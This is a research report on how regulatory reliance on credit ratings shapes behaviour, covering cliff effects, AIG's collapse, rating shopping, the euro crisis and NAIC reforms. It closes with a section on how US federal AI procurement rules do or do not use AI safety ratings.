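| BBB- and BB+ | BBB- or better | BBB- | Investment grade |
| BBB- and BB+ | BB+ or worse | BB+ | Junk |

A third rating can therefore help the company but never hurt it. In data from 2000 to 2008, companies with a split like this were about twice as likely as others to add a Fitch rating. Investors demanded about 41 basis points less extra interest from them if Fitch decided in their favour than if it decided against them. Away from the line, adding a Fitch rating had no detectable effect on borrowing costs. Fitch's ratings were the worst of the three at predicting default and added nothing significant to the other two. It is hard to see why a company would pay for such a rating except for its effect under the rules.

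Companies choose when to hire Fitch, so those that did may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't observe. But if hiring Fitch had itself revealed good or bad news about a company, borrowing costs would probably have moved on average when the Fitch rating arrived, and they did not.

A private rule can have a similar effect to a law. The bank Lehman Brothers ran an index of investment-grade bonds that many fund managers used as a benchmark. In January 2005, Lehman announced that from July the index would define investment grade by the middle of the three agencies' ratings. It had previously left out Fitch's. No rating or official regulation had changed. Chen and colleagues followed 57 bonds that the new definition moved out of junk. These bonds earned about 1.3% more than expected around the announcement and 3.1% more by July, and daily trading in them doubled.

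Funds that track the index had to buy some of these bonds. But bonds too small to join the index also rose in price, so other investors seem to have adopted Lehman's definition. The change also gave a reprieve to General Motors and Ford, whose bonds investors had been selling because they expected S&P to cut them to junk. Under the new definition, the two carmakers would remain investment grade as long as Moody's and Fitch both rated them that way.

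### What companies do near a line

The threshold model described earlier predicts that companies make the most effort when they are close to a cliff. Kisgen (2006), in *Credit Ratings and Capital Structure*, found that companies close to an upgrade or a downgrade relied less on borrowing and more on selling shares to raise money than companies in the middle of a grade. A company that owes less is more likely to repay its debts, so this response made the companies safer in the sense that a credit rating is meant to measure. *Do Credit Ratings Really Affect Capital Structure?* confirms the basic pattern but argues that it fits only some kinds of company.

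Companies also try to regain their rating after a downgrade. The percentages in *Do Firms Target Credit Ratings or Leverage Levels?* (Kisgen, 2009) imply that in the year after a downgrade, a company with $10 billion in assets would typically borrow $150–200 million less, relative to what it raised from shareholders, than a similar company whose rating hadn't fallen. Companies downgraded to junk were about twice as likely as others to pay down debt. Upgrades had no such effect, which suggests that managers defend a minimum rating but don't keep trying for a higher one.

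Companies also respond to how a rating agency calculates their debt. Moody's adjusts the debt that companies report before it rates them, and in 2006 it changed several of these adjustments. Some companies then looked more or less indebted to Moody's, though their businesses had not changed. Kisgen (2019) reports in *The impact of credit ratings on corporate behavior* that the following year, those companies changed how they raised money and how much they invested. Their response may have been useful if the new method measured debt better, but if it measured debt worse, they may have turned down good investments to satisfy a formula.

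### Insurers that have to sell

A cliff also affects bondholders. Insurers held about a third of America's investment-grade corporate bonds, and those short of capital could find it expensive to keep a bond that had fallen to junk. *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Markets* (Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad, 2009 working paper; journal article 2011) studied 1,179 bonds downgraded to junk between 2001 and 2005 and found that insurers with less spare capital were more likely to sell at once.

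In the first three weeks after a downgrade, the typical bond lost more than 11% beyond what market movements would explain, then regained most of it by the sixteenth week. The recovery suggests that investors were not reacting only to bad news about the company, which should have lowered the price permanently. Bonds that mostly belonged to insurers short of capital lost over 14% in five weeks, compared with less than 8% for bonds owned by stronger insurers. Besides pushing insurers to sell, the rule reduced the number of buyers, because the investors most used to owning such bonds were other insurers under the same rule.

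Ellul and colleagues also checked bonds that agencies had downgraded to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. These bonds had bad news too, but their prices did not fall and recover to a comparable degree. Ambrose, Cai and Helwege found that insurers sold little after downgrades compared with what they kept, which weakens the argument that their sales moved prices. Ellul and colleagues answer that even modest sales can move prices when buyers are scarce. Chen and colleagues call the evidence mixed, so the existence of forced sales is better established than their effect on prices.

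### How a downgrade drained AIG of cash

Private contracts can also contain cliffs, and these helped bring down AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, in September 2008. An AIG subsidiary had sold credit default swaps, in which the seller takes a fee and promises to cover the buyer's loss if a bond defaults. Many of these swaps covered securities built from risky mortgages. Buyers had accepted little collateral at first because AIG's own credit rating was excellent, but the contracts required AIG to hand over more, usually in cash, if the insured securities lost value or AIG's rating fell.

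Nine years earlier, Partnoy had described how such contracts worked. They often included a table that set, for each credit rating, how much one side could owe the other without posting collateral. Suppose AIG has insured $1 billion of securities that are now worth $850 million, so it owes $150 million. If the contract lets a company rated AA- owe $100 million without collateral, AIG must post $50 million. If the limit for a company rated A- is only $25 million, a downgrade to A- raises the required collateral to $125 million. AIG must then find another $75 million immediately, even though the value of the insured securities has not changed.

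In practice, AIG collapsed in several steps. As mortgage securities lost value in 2007 and 2008, AIG handed over more and more collateral, totalling over $16 billion by the end of July 2008. Meanwhile, its life insurance companies had lent out bonds in return for cash and put much of that cash into mortgage securities. The borrowers increasingly used their right to return the bonds and ask for their cash back.

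On 15 September, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three agencies downgraded AIG. S&P cut its rating by three steps, from AA- to A-, and Moody's and Fitch cut theirs by two. The company later reported that the downgrades alone left it needing more than $20 billion for extra collateral and for contracts that customers could now cancel. Its swaps business needed about $32 billion in roughly two weeks when further falls in the market are included.

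AIG had about a trillion dollars in assets, but it couldn't sell enough of them in a few days, and insurance regulators limited how much it could take from its subsidiaries. It could no longer get short-term loans. Banks tried to arrange a $75 billion private loan and failed. On 16 September the Federal Reserve offered to lend up to $85 billion, and the government took a stake of almost 80% in return.

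The downgrades turned a growing shortage of cash into an immediate one, but they did not create AIG's losses. AIG had been handing over collateral for months before its rating fell, and the borrowers of its bonds would have wanted their cash back even without a downgrade. The official inquiry into the crisis mainly blamed AIG for selling so many swaps without setting aside capital or protecting itself against losses. But the contracts put the rating agencies in the same circular position that S&P had struggled with after Enron, because a lower rating would itself make AIG less able to pay.

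### Mortgage bundles and rating shopping

The securities that AIG insured got high ratings partly because banks designed them to. A bank can put $100 million of loans into a bundle and sell claims on the repayments in slices. Owners of the top slice are paid first, so they lose money only after the slices below are wiped out. If an agency gives AAA to the top $80 million, the loans can lose 20% before the AAA investors lose anything. If it gives AAA to the top $90 million, that margin falls to 10%, and a 15% loss would cost those investors $5 million.

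A larger AAA slice was valuable partly because American rules from 2001 usually required a bank to hold $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home mortgages, but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA securities. Banks could lower their capital requirement by turning mortgages into AAA bonds, even if the mortgages were the same. MacKenzie and Bamford described how banks used the agencies' own software to find the riskiest mix of loans that would still pass. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Alchemy of CDO Credit Ratings*, found that bundles of corporate loans had strikingly uniform structures, as one would expect if banks were designing them to fit the same model.

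The agencies also departed from their own models. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of loans or other bonds. They found that one leading agency often approved a larger AAA slice than its model supported. The increases were largest where the model supported the smallest AAA slices, and the CDOs with the largest increases later suffered the worst downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default-rate standard for AA. Better models alone would not have prevented this, because the agency could override them.

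Agencies had a reason to be generous because the seller of a CDO chose and paid them. The seller could also engage in rating shopping, choosing among raters or their results to get the most favourable rating. This can inflate published grades even if every rater is honest. Suppose three agencies would give AAA to 78%, 82% and 90% of a complicated bundle. The seller hires the third, and investors see a figure about 7 points above the average opinion. For a simple bundle, the opinions might be 82%, 83% and 84%, and shopping would gain only 1 point. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) argued in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* that sellers gain most from shopping when products are hard to judge.

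Benmelech and Dlugosz found evidence consistent with shopping in a second study, *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2010). Securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, perhaps because the seller had avoided less favourable opinions. The evidence is weaker for ordinary corporate bonds, where companies nearly always get ratings from both S&P and Moody's. Bongaerts and colleagues found signs of shopping only around the junk line. When S&P and Moody's disagreed, adding Fitch improved the rating that counted about 65% of the time on average, but about 85% of the time when Fitch's rating could lift the bond out of junk.

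Competition can make the problem worse, since an agency that loses customers to a more generous rival may relax its standards. Chen and colleagues cite research by Becker and Milbourn showing that the quality of S&P's and Moody's ratings gradually declined after Fitch entered the market. AI developers now have less opportunity to shop for ratings, because groups such as the Future of Life Institute grade them without being hired and publish every result. They would have more opportunity if a rule let each developer choose and pay its own rater.

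### Whether euro crisis downgrades confirmed themselves

During the euro crisis, which began in Greece in late 2009, several European governments accused the rating agencies of causing the trouble they predicted. They argued that a downgrade was self-confirming because it raised the government's interest costs and so made default more likely.

Higher interest rates alone raise a government's costs slowly. Suppose a government owes as much as its country produces in a year, and a seventh of the debt falls due each year. If interest rates rise by 2 percentage points, its annual interest bill rises by about 0.3% of national income in the first year and by 2% after seven years. A downgrade could cause a default much sooner if investors refused to renew the debt, or if a rule cut off the country's banks from funding.

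The European Central Bank had such a rule. It accepted bonds as security for loans to banks only if the bonds had a high enough rating. S&P cut Greece to junk in April 2010. If the other agencies had followed, Greek banks could have lost their main source of cash. Within a week, the central bank suspended the minimum rating for Greek government bonds, and in 2011 it did the same for Ireland and Portugal. Cypriot government bonds stopped qualifying in June 2012, after Fitch cut the country to junk, and the central bank did not waive the minimum rating for them until May 2013.

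Good evidence supports parts of the loop. Afonso, Furceri and Gomes (2012), in *Sovereign Credit Ratings and Financial Markets Linkages*, found that European governments' borrowing costs rose after bad announcements from the agencies. Over one or two weeks, however, rising costs also predicted bad announcements. Gärtner, Griesbach and Jung (2011), in *PIGS or Lambs?*, estimated what rating each country's economy would normally have earned, and treated any difference from the actual rating as arbitrary. This arbitrary part also affected borrowing costs, so an unjustified downgrade could in principle have started the loop. But the difference may reflect something the agencies knew and the model left out, such as doubts about a government's accounts.

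Downgrading a government can also hurt companies that have done nothing wrong, because agencies seldom rate a company above its own government. If a government falls from A to A-, a local company rated A will probably fall with it, while one already at A- can keep its rating. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) compared companies rated at or above their government with companies rated below it. After a government's downgrade, the first group faced higher borrowing costs and cut investment and borrowing by more. *Bank Ratings and Lending Supply* (Adelino and Ferreira, 2016) made the same comparison for banks and found that those rated at or above their government reduced lending more.

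Both groups were in the same country and the same recession, so the downgrades probably caused much of the difference. But the companies at the ceiling were also the country's strongest and may have had closer ties to the government. Lower investment and lending would shrink the economy and the government's tax revenue, so these studies support a step in the loop that critics of the agencies had often only assumed.

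The full claim requires a government to default because of a downgrade when it would otherwise have paid. Greece defaulted on private lenders in 2012, and they lost more than half the face value of their bonds. But in late 2009, before its rating was cut to junk, the Greek government had announced that its deficit would be roughly twice the previous forecast. It would probably have needed to restructure its debt whatever the rating agencies did. Moody's cut Portugal by four steps to junk in July 2011, and borrowing costs jumped, yet Portugal never defaulted on its bonds. It already had a rescue loan that let it stay out of the bond market for several years, so its case doesn't show what the downgrade would have done without the loan.

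Spain is a better test of whether a downgrade is enough to start the loop. In the summer of 2012 the European Central Bank promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro, then offered to buy the bonds of countries in difficulty. In October S&P cut Spain by two steps to BBB-, just above junk, but Spain's borrowing costs had fallen by the end of the year. Similarly, investors bought more American government bonds after S&P removed the country's AAA rating in August 2011. In both cases investors were confident that someone would keep lending, and the downgrade did not start the loop.

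The downgrades probably made the crisis worse in the weakest countries by raising borrowing costs and reducing investment at companies and banks under the ceiling. The evidence doesn't show that they caused a default that would not otherwise have happened. The rule could still give one agency great influence over a country. The central bank accepted the best rating from four agencies, and for several years after Portugal left its rescue programme in 2014, only DBRS rated it investment grade. A one-step downgrade by DBRS would have made Portuguese government bonds ineligible for the central bank's ordinary lending and bond purchases.

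## What happened when rules stopped relying on credit ratings

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments set out to remove credit ratings from their rules. Those rules had pushed insurers to sell downgraded bonds and rewarded banks for seeking out any highly rated asset. The US Office of Financial Research (2016) notes, for instance, that AIG reported selling $379 billion of its swaps to lower other institutions' capital requirements rather than their risk.

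Regulators were slow to remove credit ratings from their rules, because without ratings they still had to decide how much capital a bank needs against a risky bond. Most countries kept ratings in at least some of their rules. Where regulators replaced them, investors adapted to the replacement.

### What the reforms required

In October 2010, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, published *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings*. The FSB asked regulators to remove references to credit rating agencies (CRAs) from their rules, or replace them with other standards of creditworthiness. It wanted to end "mechanistic" reliance, where investors buy or sell because a rating has crossed a line, without judging the risk themselves. Investors could still use ratings as one source among several. Large banks were to assess everything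 they held, and small banks only the holdings that could seriously hurt them. The FSB also opposed collateral agreements like AIG's.

But the FSB told regulators to remove a rating from a rule only once they had a safe alternative, and in many countries that condition determined whether they removed it.

The United States went furthest. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the country's main legislative response to the crisis, required every federal agency to replace the references to ratings in its rules with another standard. The Federal Reserve (2011) found 46 references in its own regulations, most of them in capital requirements. The law also conflicted with the international bank standards set by the Basel Committee. According to OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Risk Based Capital Guidelines Market Risk Alternatives to Credit Ratings*, the three agencies had to leave some of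 the committee's methods out of a 2011 proposal because those methods used ratings.

Over the next few years, American agencies chose a different substitute for almost every rule.

| American rule | What replaced the rating |
|---|---|
| Which bonds a national bank may buy | The bank's own judgement that the issuer has adequate capacity to pay |
| Capital against loans to foreign governments | A country-risk scale from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries |
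| Capital against loans to companies | The same charge for nearly every company |
| Capital against slices of loan bundles | A formula based on the size of the slices below and the share of loans in arrears |
| What a money market fund may buy | The fund's own judgement that a security carries minimal credit risk |
| How far a broker must mark down its bonds when calculating its capital | The broker's own judgement, guided by a list of factors |

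Money market funds hold short-term debt for savers who may want their cash back at any time. The Securities and Exchange Commission used to limit these funds to securities in the top two short-term rating grades. Since it changed the rule in 2015, each fund has had to judge the risk itself, though it may still consult ratings.

The uniform charge for company loans shows the drawback of a simple substitute for ratings. Under the Basel Committee's ratings-based approach, a bank needs $1.60 of capital against a $100 loan to a company rated AAA, but $12 if the company's rating is below BB-. The American standard requires $8 for both. Nobody can lower that charge by shopping for a better rating, and a downgrade doesn't raise it. But the bank also saves no capital by lending to the safer company, and the riskier one pays more interest.

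Some of the other substitutes still rely on outside ratings. The FSB (2014) lists the factors a broker may consider, including outside credit assessments and whether a bond belongs to an index. Bond indexes often use ratings to decide which bonds to include, as Lehman's did, so a broker that checks the index is partly relying on ratings. The OECD's country scale is itself a grade from an outside body.

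The European Union was more cautious. Regulation 462/2013 set a goal of deleting all references to ratings used for regulatory purposes in EU law by 1 January 2020, provided that the EU had introduced suitable alternatives. The EU's capital rules for banks and insurers still use ratings.

In 2014 the Basel Committee proposed basing the capital a bank must hold against a company loan on the company's revenue and debt instead of its credit rating. After objections, its next draft brought ratings back. The final version, from 2017, added a due diligence requirement. A bank must investigate the borrower, and if it finds more risk than the rating implies, it must hold at least as much capital as the next riskier rating category requires. For a $100 loan to a company rated BBB, that means at least $8 instead of $6. Banks may never use their investigations to hold less capital, but they also have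 little reason to look hard for problems, since finding any would cost them money.

### From ratings to modelled losses

The best evidence on what happens when rules stop relying on credit ratings comes from American insurers, because their regulators stopped using ratings for mortgage securities but kept using them for other bonds. US states regulate insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC sorts bonds into six categories, which determine how much capital an insurer must hold against them. For life insurers, the requirement rises from 0.4% of a bond's value in the safest category to 30% in the riskiest. Until 2009, a bond's credit rating determined its category.

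When the mortgage market collapsed, rating agencies downgraded to junk nearly 70% of the mortgage securities they had originally rated AAA (NAIC, 2024). Under the existing rule, life insurers' capital charges for mortgage securities would have risen from about $2 billion to more than $14 billion. Life insurers were asking for relief by October 2009, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Life Insurance Firms Seek Relief as Slumping Non-Agency MBS Push Capital Requirements* (2009).

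The NAIC instead hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate losses on securities backed by home loans, starting at the end of 2009, and BlackRock to do the same for securities backed by commercial property loans a year later. The change covered only securities without a guarantee from a government-backed agency, but the first round of modelling still had to cover 22,000 of them.

Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, explain how a forecast becomes a capital charge. Suppose a security has a face value of $100 and PIMCO expects investors to lose $12 of it. The regulator then treats $88 as its "intrinsic price". The insurer compares this with the book value, which is the value of the security in its own accounts:

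(book value − intrinsic price) / book value

A larger result puts the security in a higher, riskier category. For a life insurer, the safest category covers results below 0.85%, and the riskiest covers those above 26.5%. The table shows the rule applied to this security at four book values, alongside the old charge for a security rated B.

| Book value | Result of the formula | Capital under the new rule | Capital under the old rule |
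|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 12.0% | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| $90 | 2.2% | $1.17 | $9.00 |
| $88 | 0% | $0.35 | $8.80 |
| $80 | Below zero | $0.32 | $8.00 |

An insurer that had written the security down to $88 or less therefore needed almost no capital against it. This was typical after the crisis, because accounting rules had made insurers write most of their mortgage securities down to market prices. Those prices averaged 81% of face value between 2009 and 2015, while the intrinsic prices averaged 86%.

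It is reasonable to stop requiring capital for a loss that the insurer has already written off, but capital is meant to absorb losses that are worse than expected. If the security in the table loses $25, an insurer that valued it at $88 gets back only $75 and has 35 cents of capital to cover the $13 shortfall.

Becker and colleagues estimate that by 2010 the reform had reduced insurers' capital requirements by more than $18 billion. A separate study by Hanley and Nikolova puts the figure at $17.6 billion, according to Ellul's *Paper Spotlight*. *Regulatory reform and risk-taking* (Becker and Opp, 2013) reports that by 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for their mortgage securities, whereas they would have needed $19.36 billion under the old system.

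### What insurers did after the change

Between 2005 and 2008, an average of 2.6% of insurers' mortgage securities were rated junk. Downgrades raised the share to 22% in 2009, and it reached 34% by 2015. The junk share of their other bonds stayed at about 5% throughout. By 2015, these mortgage securities made up about 8% of insurers' portfolios but 40% of the junk they held.

The difference arose mainly because insurers became much more willing to keep downgraded mortgage securities. They went on selling corporate bonds after downgrades to junk. Becker and colleagues calculate that a downgrade from the lowest investment-grade category to junk led to 2.2 percentage points less selling than before. For comparison, insurers sold some of their holding in about 13% of cases in an average year. The later version of the study, *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp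 and Saidi, 2022), adds that insurers short of money responded most.

Insurers might also have kept mortgage securities because their tastes changed after the crisis. To rule this out, Becker and colleagues used the thresholds in the new rule. A security that the formula puts at 2.9% needs 1.3% capital, while an almost equally risky one at 3.0% needs 4.6%. Life insurers were more likely to sell securities just above a threshold than those just below it, by between 1.2 and 6.3 percentage points depending on the category, so the capital charge itself affected their decisions. The NAIC had replaced the raters but kept six categories, and cliff effects continued at the new boundaries.

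Home and car insurers mostly didn't react to these thresholds. Their capital requirements depend more on the insurance they sell than on the bonds they own, so a higher charge on one security matters less to them.

The reform also raised insurers' share of newly issued junk mortgage securities by 4.6 percentage points relative to other mortgage securities. But few such securities were issued after the crisis, so these purchases added only modestly to insurers' risk. Retirement Income Journal's *‘Capital Arbitrage’ Helped PE-Led Insurers* describes another study that found insurers led by private equity firms bought heavily once the charges had fallen.

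*Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* (Hanley and Nikolova, 2013) reaches similar conclusions and gives more weight to the benefits. After the reform, insurers sold fewer distressed mortgage securities and were less likely to sell corporate bonds just to book a profit, a common way to offset losses elsewhere. But they raised less capital from outside investors and bought more low-rated mortgage securities. The insurers that had saved the most capital were the most likely to buy these securities. Ellul adds that insurers whose portfolios had done worst in the crisis were among the more eager buyers.

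The reform therefore achieved one of its aims, since a downgrade of a mortgage security no longer pushed insurers to sell. The extra risk is harder to blame on the loss of ratings, because the NAIC replaced ratings with forecasts and, at the same time, began to subtract insurers' past write-offs when setting charges. Becker and colleagues don't consider the forecasts very different from ratings, since Moody's ratings also reflect expected losses. The NAIC could have used the same forecasts and still kept a minimum charge for risky securities, whatever their book value. The lower charges probably caused most of the risk-taking.

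Regulators may have been serving the industry, or they may have wanted to prevent forced sales when insurers were already losing money and would have struggled to raise capital. Large life insurers gained the most, but they would have under either motive, because they tended to hold more mortgage securities. The scope of the relief is better evidence of the regulators' motive, because the relief was permanent and covered securities that nobody had issued yet, and neither feature was necessary to prevent forced sales in 2009.

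### Why ratings were hard to remove

The NAIC could replace ratings because it was dealing with one type of security and could buy forecasts for the whole industry. Few other regulators were in that position. The FSB (2013) listed the main obstacles as the lack of suitable alternatives, the weakness of small firms' own assessments, and the continued use of ratings in private contracts. When it reviewed its members' plans a year later, very few members had proposed an alternative.

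Market prices seem to be the easiest substitute for credit ratings to use. If investors demand much more interest from one company than from another, they probably consider it riskier. But prices exist only for debt that investors regularly trade, and they can change within hours. If every bank had to sell a bond once its price fell below a certain level, the first sales would push the price down and trigger more sales. The FSB warned that relying on a small number of such measures could recreate the herd behaviour that ratings had caused. The Basel Committee concluded that market indicators were not enough on their own for its rules on how much cash and easily sold assets banks must hold.

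Large banks have their own models of credit risk. But a bank that grades its own loans benefits from generous grades, and the FSB told supervisors to guard against this. The Basel Committee had also found that capital calculations varied significantly between banks, partly because some held riskier loans and partly because the banks and their supervisors followed different practices.

Small institutions can't easily do their own credit analysis. Suppose an analyst costs $200,000 a year. That is 0.0004% of the assets of a $50 billion pension fund, but 0.4% of the assets of a $50 million fund, which could cancel out much of the extra return from owning corporate bonds instead of government ones. A published rating spreads the cost of one analysis across thousands of investors. In an OECD survey that the FSB cites, every pension fund used ratings, and over 90% had formal investment guidelines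 that required them to.

Those guidelines are private documents, as are collateral agreements and the instructions that investors give to fund managers, so changing the law doesn't remove ratings from them. France and India told the FSB that their supervisors had no power to make firms rewrite private collateral agreements. Even willing firms might hesitate, because both sides have to agree on a replacement for the rating, which has the advantage that neither side controls it. Some countries planned no action because their laws didn't mention ratings, but the FSB thought these countries might be underestimating how much investors relied on ratings anyway.

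### A finer scale and a new kind of rating

Insurers' other bonds stayed under the ratings system, because section 939A applies only to federal agencies and the states regulate insurance. That system had put bonds into six categories, each with one capital charge. Bonds rated AAA and A- were in the same category, so a life insurer needed 39 cents of capital per $100 of either. Because the A- bonds paid more interest, insurers had a reason to buy the riskiest bonds in each category. In 2021 the NAIC therefore replaced the six charges with twenty, which lowered the charge for AAA bonds to 16 cents and raised it for A- bonds to $1.02.

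*Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how life insurers responded. Many turned to private letter ratings, which an agency shares with a borrower and its investors but does not publish. The share of life insurers' bonds with such a rating rose from about 5% at the end of 2020 to 10.4% four years later.

The private ratings appear to be generous. When a company had issued bonds with both kinds of rating, the privately rated bond had a capital charge about 1.9 percentage points lower in the same quarter, after the researchers allowed for differences in the bonds' terms. When a bond switched from a public to a private rating, its charge usually fell. Yet among bonds with the same grade, investors demanded about 0.95 percentage points more interest on those with private ratings, roughly the usual gap between BBB and BB. If the privately rated bonds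 were safer, for example because the company had pledged property against them, investors would have accepted less interest.

To find out whether the new scale caused the shift, Gschossmann and colleagues compared insurers by how much the new charges would have cost them on the bonds they already owned. Before 2021, the share of private ratings followed a similar path at insurers with high and low exposure. Afterwards it grew faster at the more exposed insurers, especially those short of capital. The growth was in bonds with private ratings, including some sold on the public market, and not in privately sold bonds with public ratings, so these insurers were not just looking for bonds that pay extra because they are hard to sell.

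On paper, the reform made the most affected insurers' portfolios safer. About half of that improvement disappears once the researchers correct for the generous private ratings. The rest remains, so the finer scale probably did some good. The reform also explains only part of the growth in private ratings. Gschossmann and colleagues attribute to it about $33 billion of insurers' demand for privately sold bonds with private ratings. That is about 8% of the privately rated bonds that life insurers held at the end of 2024.

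The NAIC's change removed a reason to buy the riskiest bond in a category, but it also made each step on the scale worth money. Getting an A- bond treated as AAA saved an insurer nothing under the old charges and 86 cents per $100 under the new ones. A finer scale has smaller jumps between steps, but it rewards a generous rating at more of them.

### Regulators that can challenge a rating

Since January 2024, insurers that want to use a private rating have generally had to file a report explaining the reasons for it, according to the NAIC. Mondaq's *NAIC committee adopts new procedures allowing discretion on rated securities* reports that in August 2024 an NAIC committee voted for a way to override ratings that look too optimistic. The power was due to start in January 2026, but KBRA, a rating agency with an interest in the matter, reported a delay. It was in operation by August 2026, according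 to the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes*.

Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026), in *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*, describe how regulators can challenge a rating. A state regulator or a member of the NAIC's staff flags a rating that seems unreasonable, and a staff committee decides whether to open a review. Insurers that own the bond have 45 days to send information, which the staff can extend to 90. If the staff's own assessment then differs from the agency's rating by at least three steps, they can ask a group of state regulators to reject the rating. Before the regulators vote, the insurer can argue its case to them and bring the agency to the meeting.

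The three-step test protects insurers from losing capital relief over an ordinary difference of opinion. But it also lets an agency work out how generous it can safely be. If the NAIC's staff think a bond deserves BBB-, they can challenge a rating of A-, which is three steps higher, but not one of BBB+. An agency that always rated bonds two steps too high would never fail the test. Insurers can also shop for ratings to some extent, because an insurer whose rating is thrown out can use one from another approved agency if the bond has one.

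Sonnichsen and colleagues, who work for the NAIC, expect regulators to use the power only in "the most egregious circumstances". They describe the overall change as a move from "blind reliance" on ratings to "informed reliance". At present, an agency needs only federal registration to qualify for the NAIC's list, and the NAIC does not check the quality of the agency's work. In August 2026 the NAIC was still revising a proposal to start checking it.

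Meanwhile, the NAIC was abandoning a plan to replace more ratings. In 2023 it had decided to model losses on collateralised loan obligations (bundles of company loans sold in slices), as it already did for mortgage securities, but it postponed the start several times. The American Academy of Actuaries then studied the NAIC's model and recommended keeping the ratings but changing the capital charges that go with them, with an extra charge for some of the thinner, riskier slices. A thin slice can lose everything soon after the slices below it are wiped out, and a letter grade alone doesn't show this. Three NAIC committees had approved the new charges by July 2026, and in August NAIC staff proposed restoring the use of ratings.

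The argument has continued since. *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports new checks on the ratings and valuations of insurers' private loans. Moody's has warned about rated note feeders, which let an insurer hold a stake in a lending fund as a rated bond. *Life insurers' fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that these save capital but that their credit risk is untested. *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that life insurers have opposed a proposed change to the capital rules for asset-backed securities.

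### Lessons for other ratings and lessons peculiar to finance

Companies still gain from a good score after a rater is replaced, and their ability to get an undeserved one depends partly on who chooses the rater. Insurers could not pick between PIMCO and BlackRock, and although both firms invest in mortgage securities themselves, Becker and colleagues found no sign that this had influenced their forecasts. Private ratings come from agencies that compete for business, and they appear to be inflated. The choice of rater should matter in the same way for any rating that a rule relies on, including one of AI safety. But independent forecasts did not keep insurers' capital requirements high, because the NAIC had also decided to require very little capital for the risks the forecasts revealed.

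Regulators also tend to relax rules when many companies fail them at once. The NAIC changed its rule when charges on mortgage securities were about to rise sharply, and the European Central Bank waived its minimum rating for Greek bonds. This may have been the right way to prevent a panic in both cases, but companies that expect such relief have less reason to prepare for a bad rating, particularly if they know their competitors would fail too.

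A regulator needs staff who can make their own assessment to overrule a rating. The NAIC has had such staff for years, and it still plans to use its new power to overrule ratings only rarely. A regulator or buyer without such staff would have to accept the rater's decision.

Other lessons depend on features of finance. Forced sales of a bond lower its price for everyone else who owns it. A rating of a company's safety practices has no such effect unless other people own something whose price depends on the rating. Subtracting past write-downs from the capital charge is also specific to financial accounts.

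Financial regulators also have the advantage that credit ratings can be checked against interest rates and defaults. Researchers could use the extra interest on bonds with private ratings as evidence that the ratings were too generous, and years of defaults can show whether an agency was right. Safety raters have no such check for the rarest and worst harms, so a regulator that replaced a poor safety rating with a worse one might not find out for years.

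## AI ratings in purchasing, insurance and law

No government buyer or law appears to set a condition based on a published AI safety rating yet. US purchasing rules direct federal agencies to judge AI models for themselves, and new laws on advanced AI rely on developers' own safety frameworks. But lawmakers have borrowed from raters' criteria, and one rater has suggested that governments could require suppliers to meet its standard. Under such a requirement, tiny differences in scores could decide who wins a contract. American health insurers already face a similar rule, and have gone to court over the effect of single phone calls on their ratings.

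### What US federal agencies ask sellers for

The US government buys so much that its contract terms can change how suppliers behave. In 2024, *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued for using that power to enforce standards on AI risk.

The main rule now in force, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), is narrower. In this memo, the White House budget director told agencies that every new contract for a large language model must require the model to be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must ask the seller for an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its training data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate these requirements. If an agency needs more, for example because the public will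 use the model, it can ask how the developer tested for bias or what standing instructions the model follows. The agency then decides whether the model complies. The memo doesn't mention any published safety rating.

Under the memo, agencies should make the requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. But the outcome depends on an official's judgement of one product, and the seller gets a chance to fix the problem. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) has passed the same two principles on to its own purchasing staff.

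Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves. An outside rating would only partly fix this, because the best-known safety ratings don't measure political neutrality and several also depend on what companies write about themselves. A developer could give a federal buyer the same documents that earned it points from a rater.

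Federal agencies could most easily use ratings when comparing bids. A footnote to the memo allows them to use sellers' disclosures for this if the invitation to bid says so. An agency could probably credit a good result from an outside test in the same way, although the memo doesn't suggest it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many other agencies, is drafting a standard contract clause for AI and published the first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), in March. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that GSA's draft terms would let the government run its own automated tests of a model's bias, truthfulness and safety. Contractors objected to the March version, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes substantial changes in the June version, which mainly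 protects government data. According to PubKGroup, the June version would stop developers from training models on the data and require them to report incidents within 72 hours and address risks from foreign control.

GSA (2026) asked for comments on the June draft of the clause before deciding whether to make a rule. In August, PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, was still asking for a clearer scope and a gradual introduction, so the clause was not yet final. Its main provisions concern how a supplier handles data rather than how an outside body grades the supplier.

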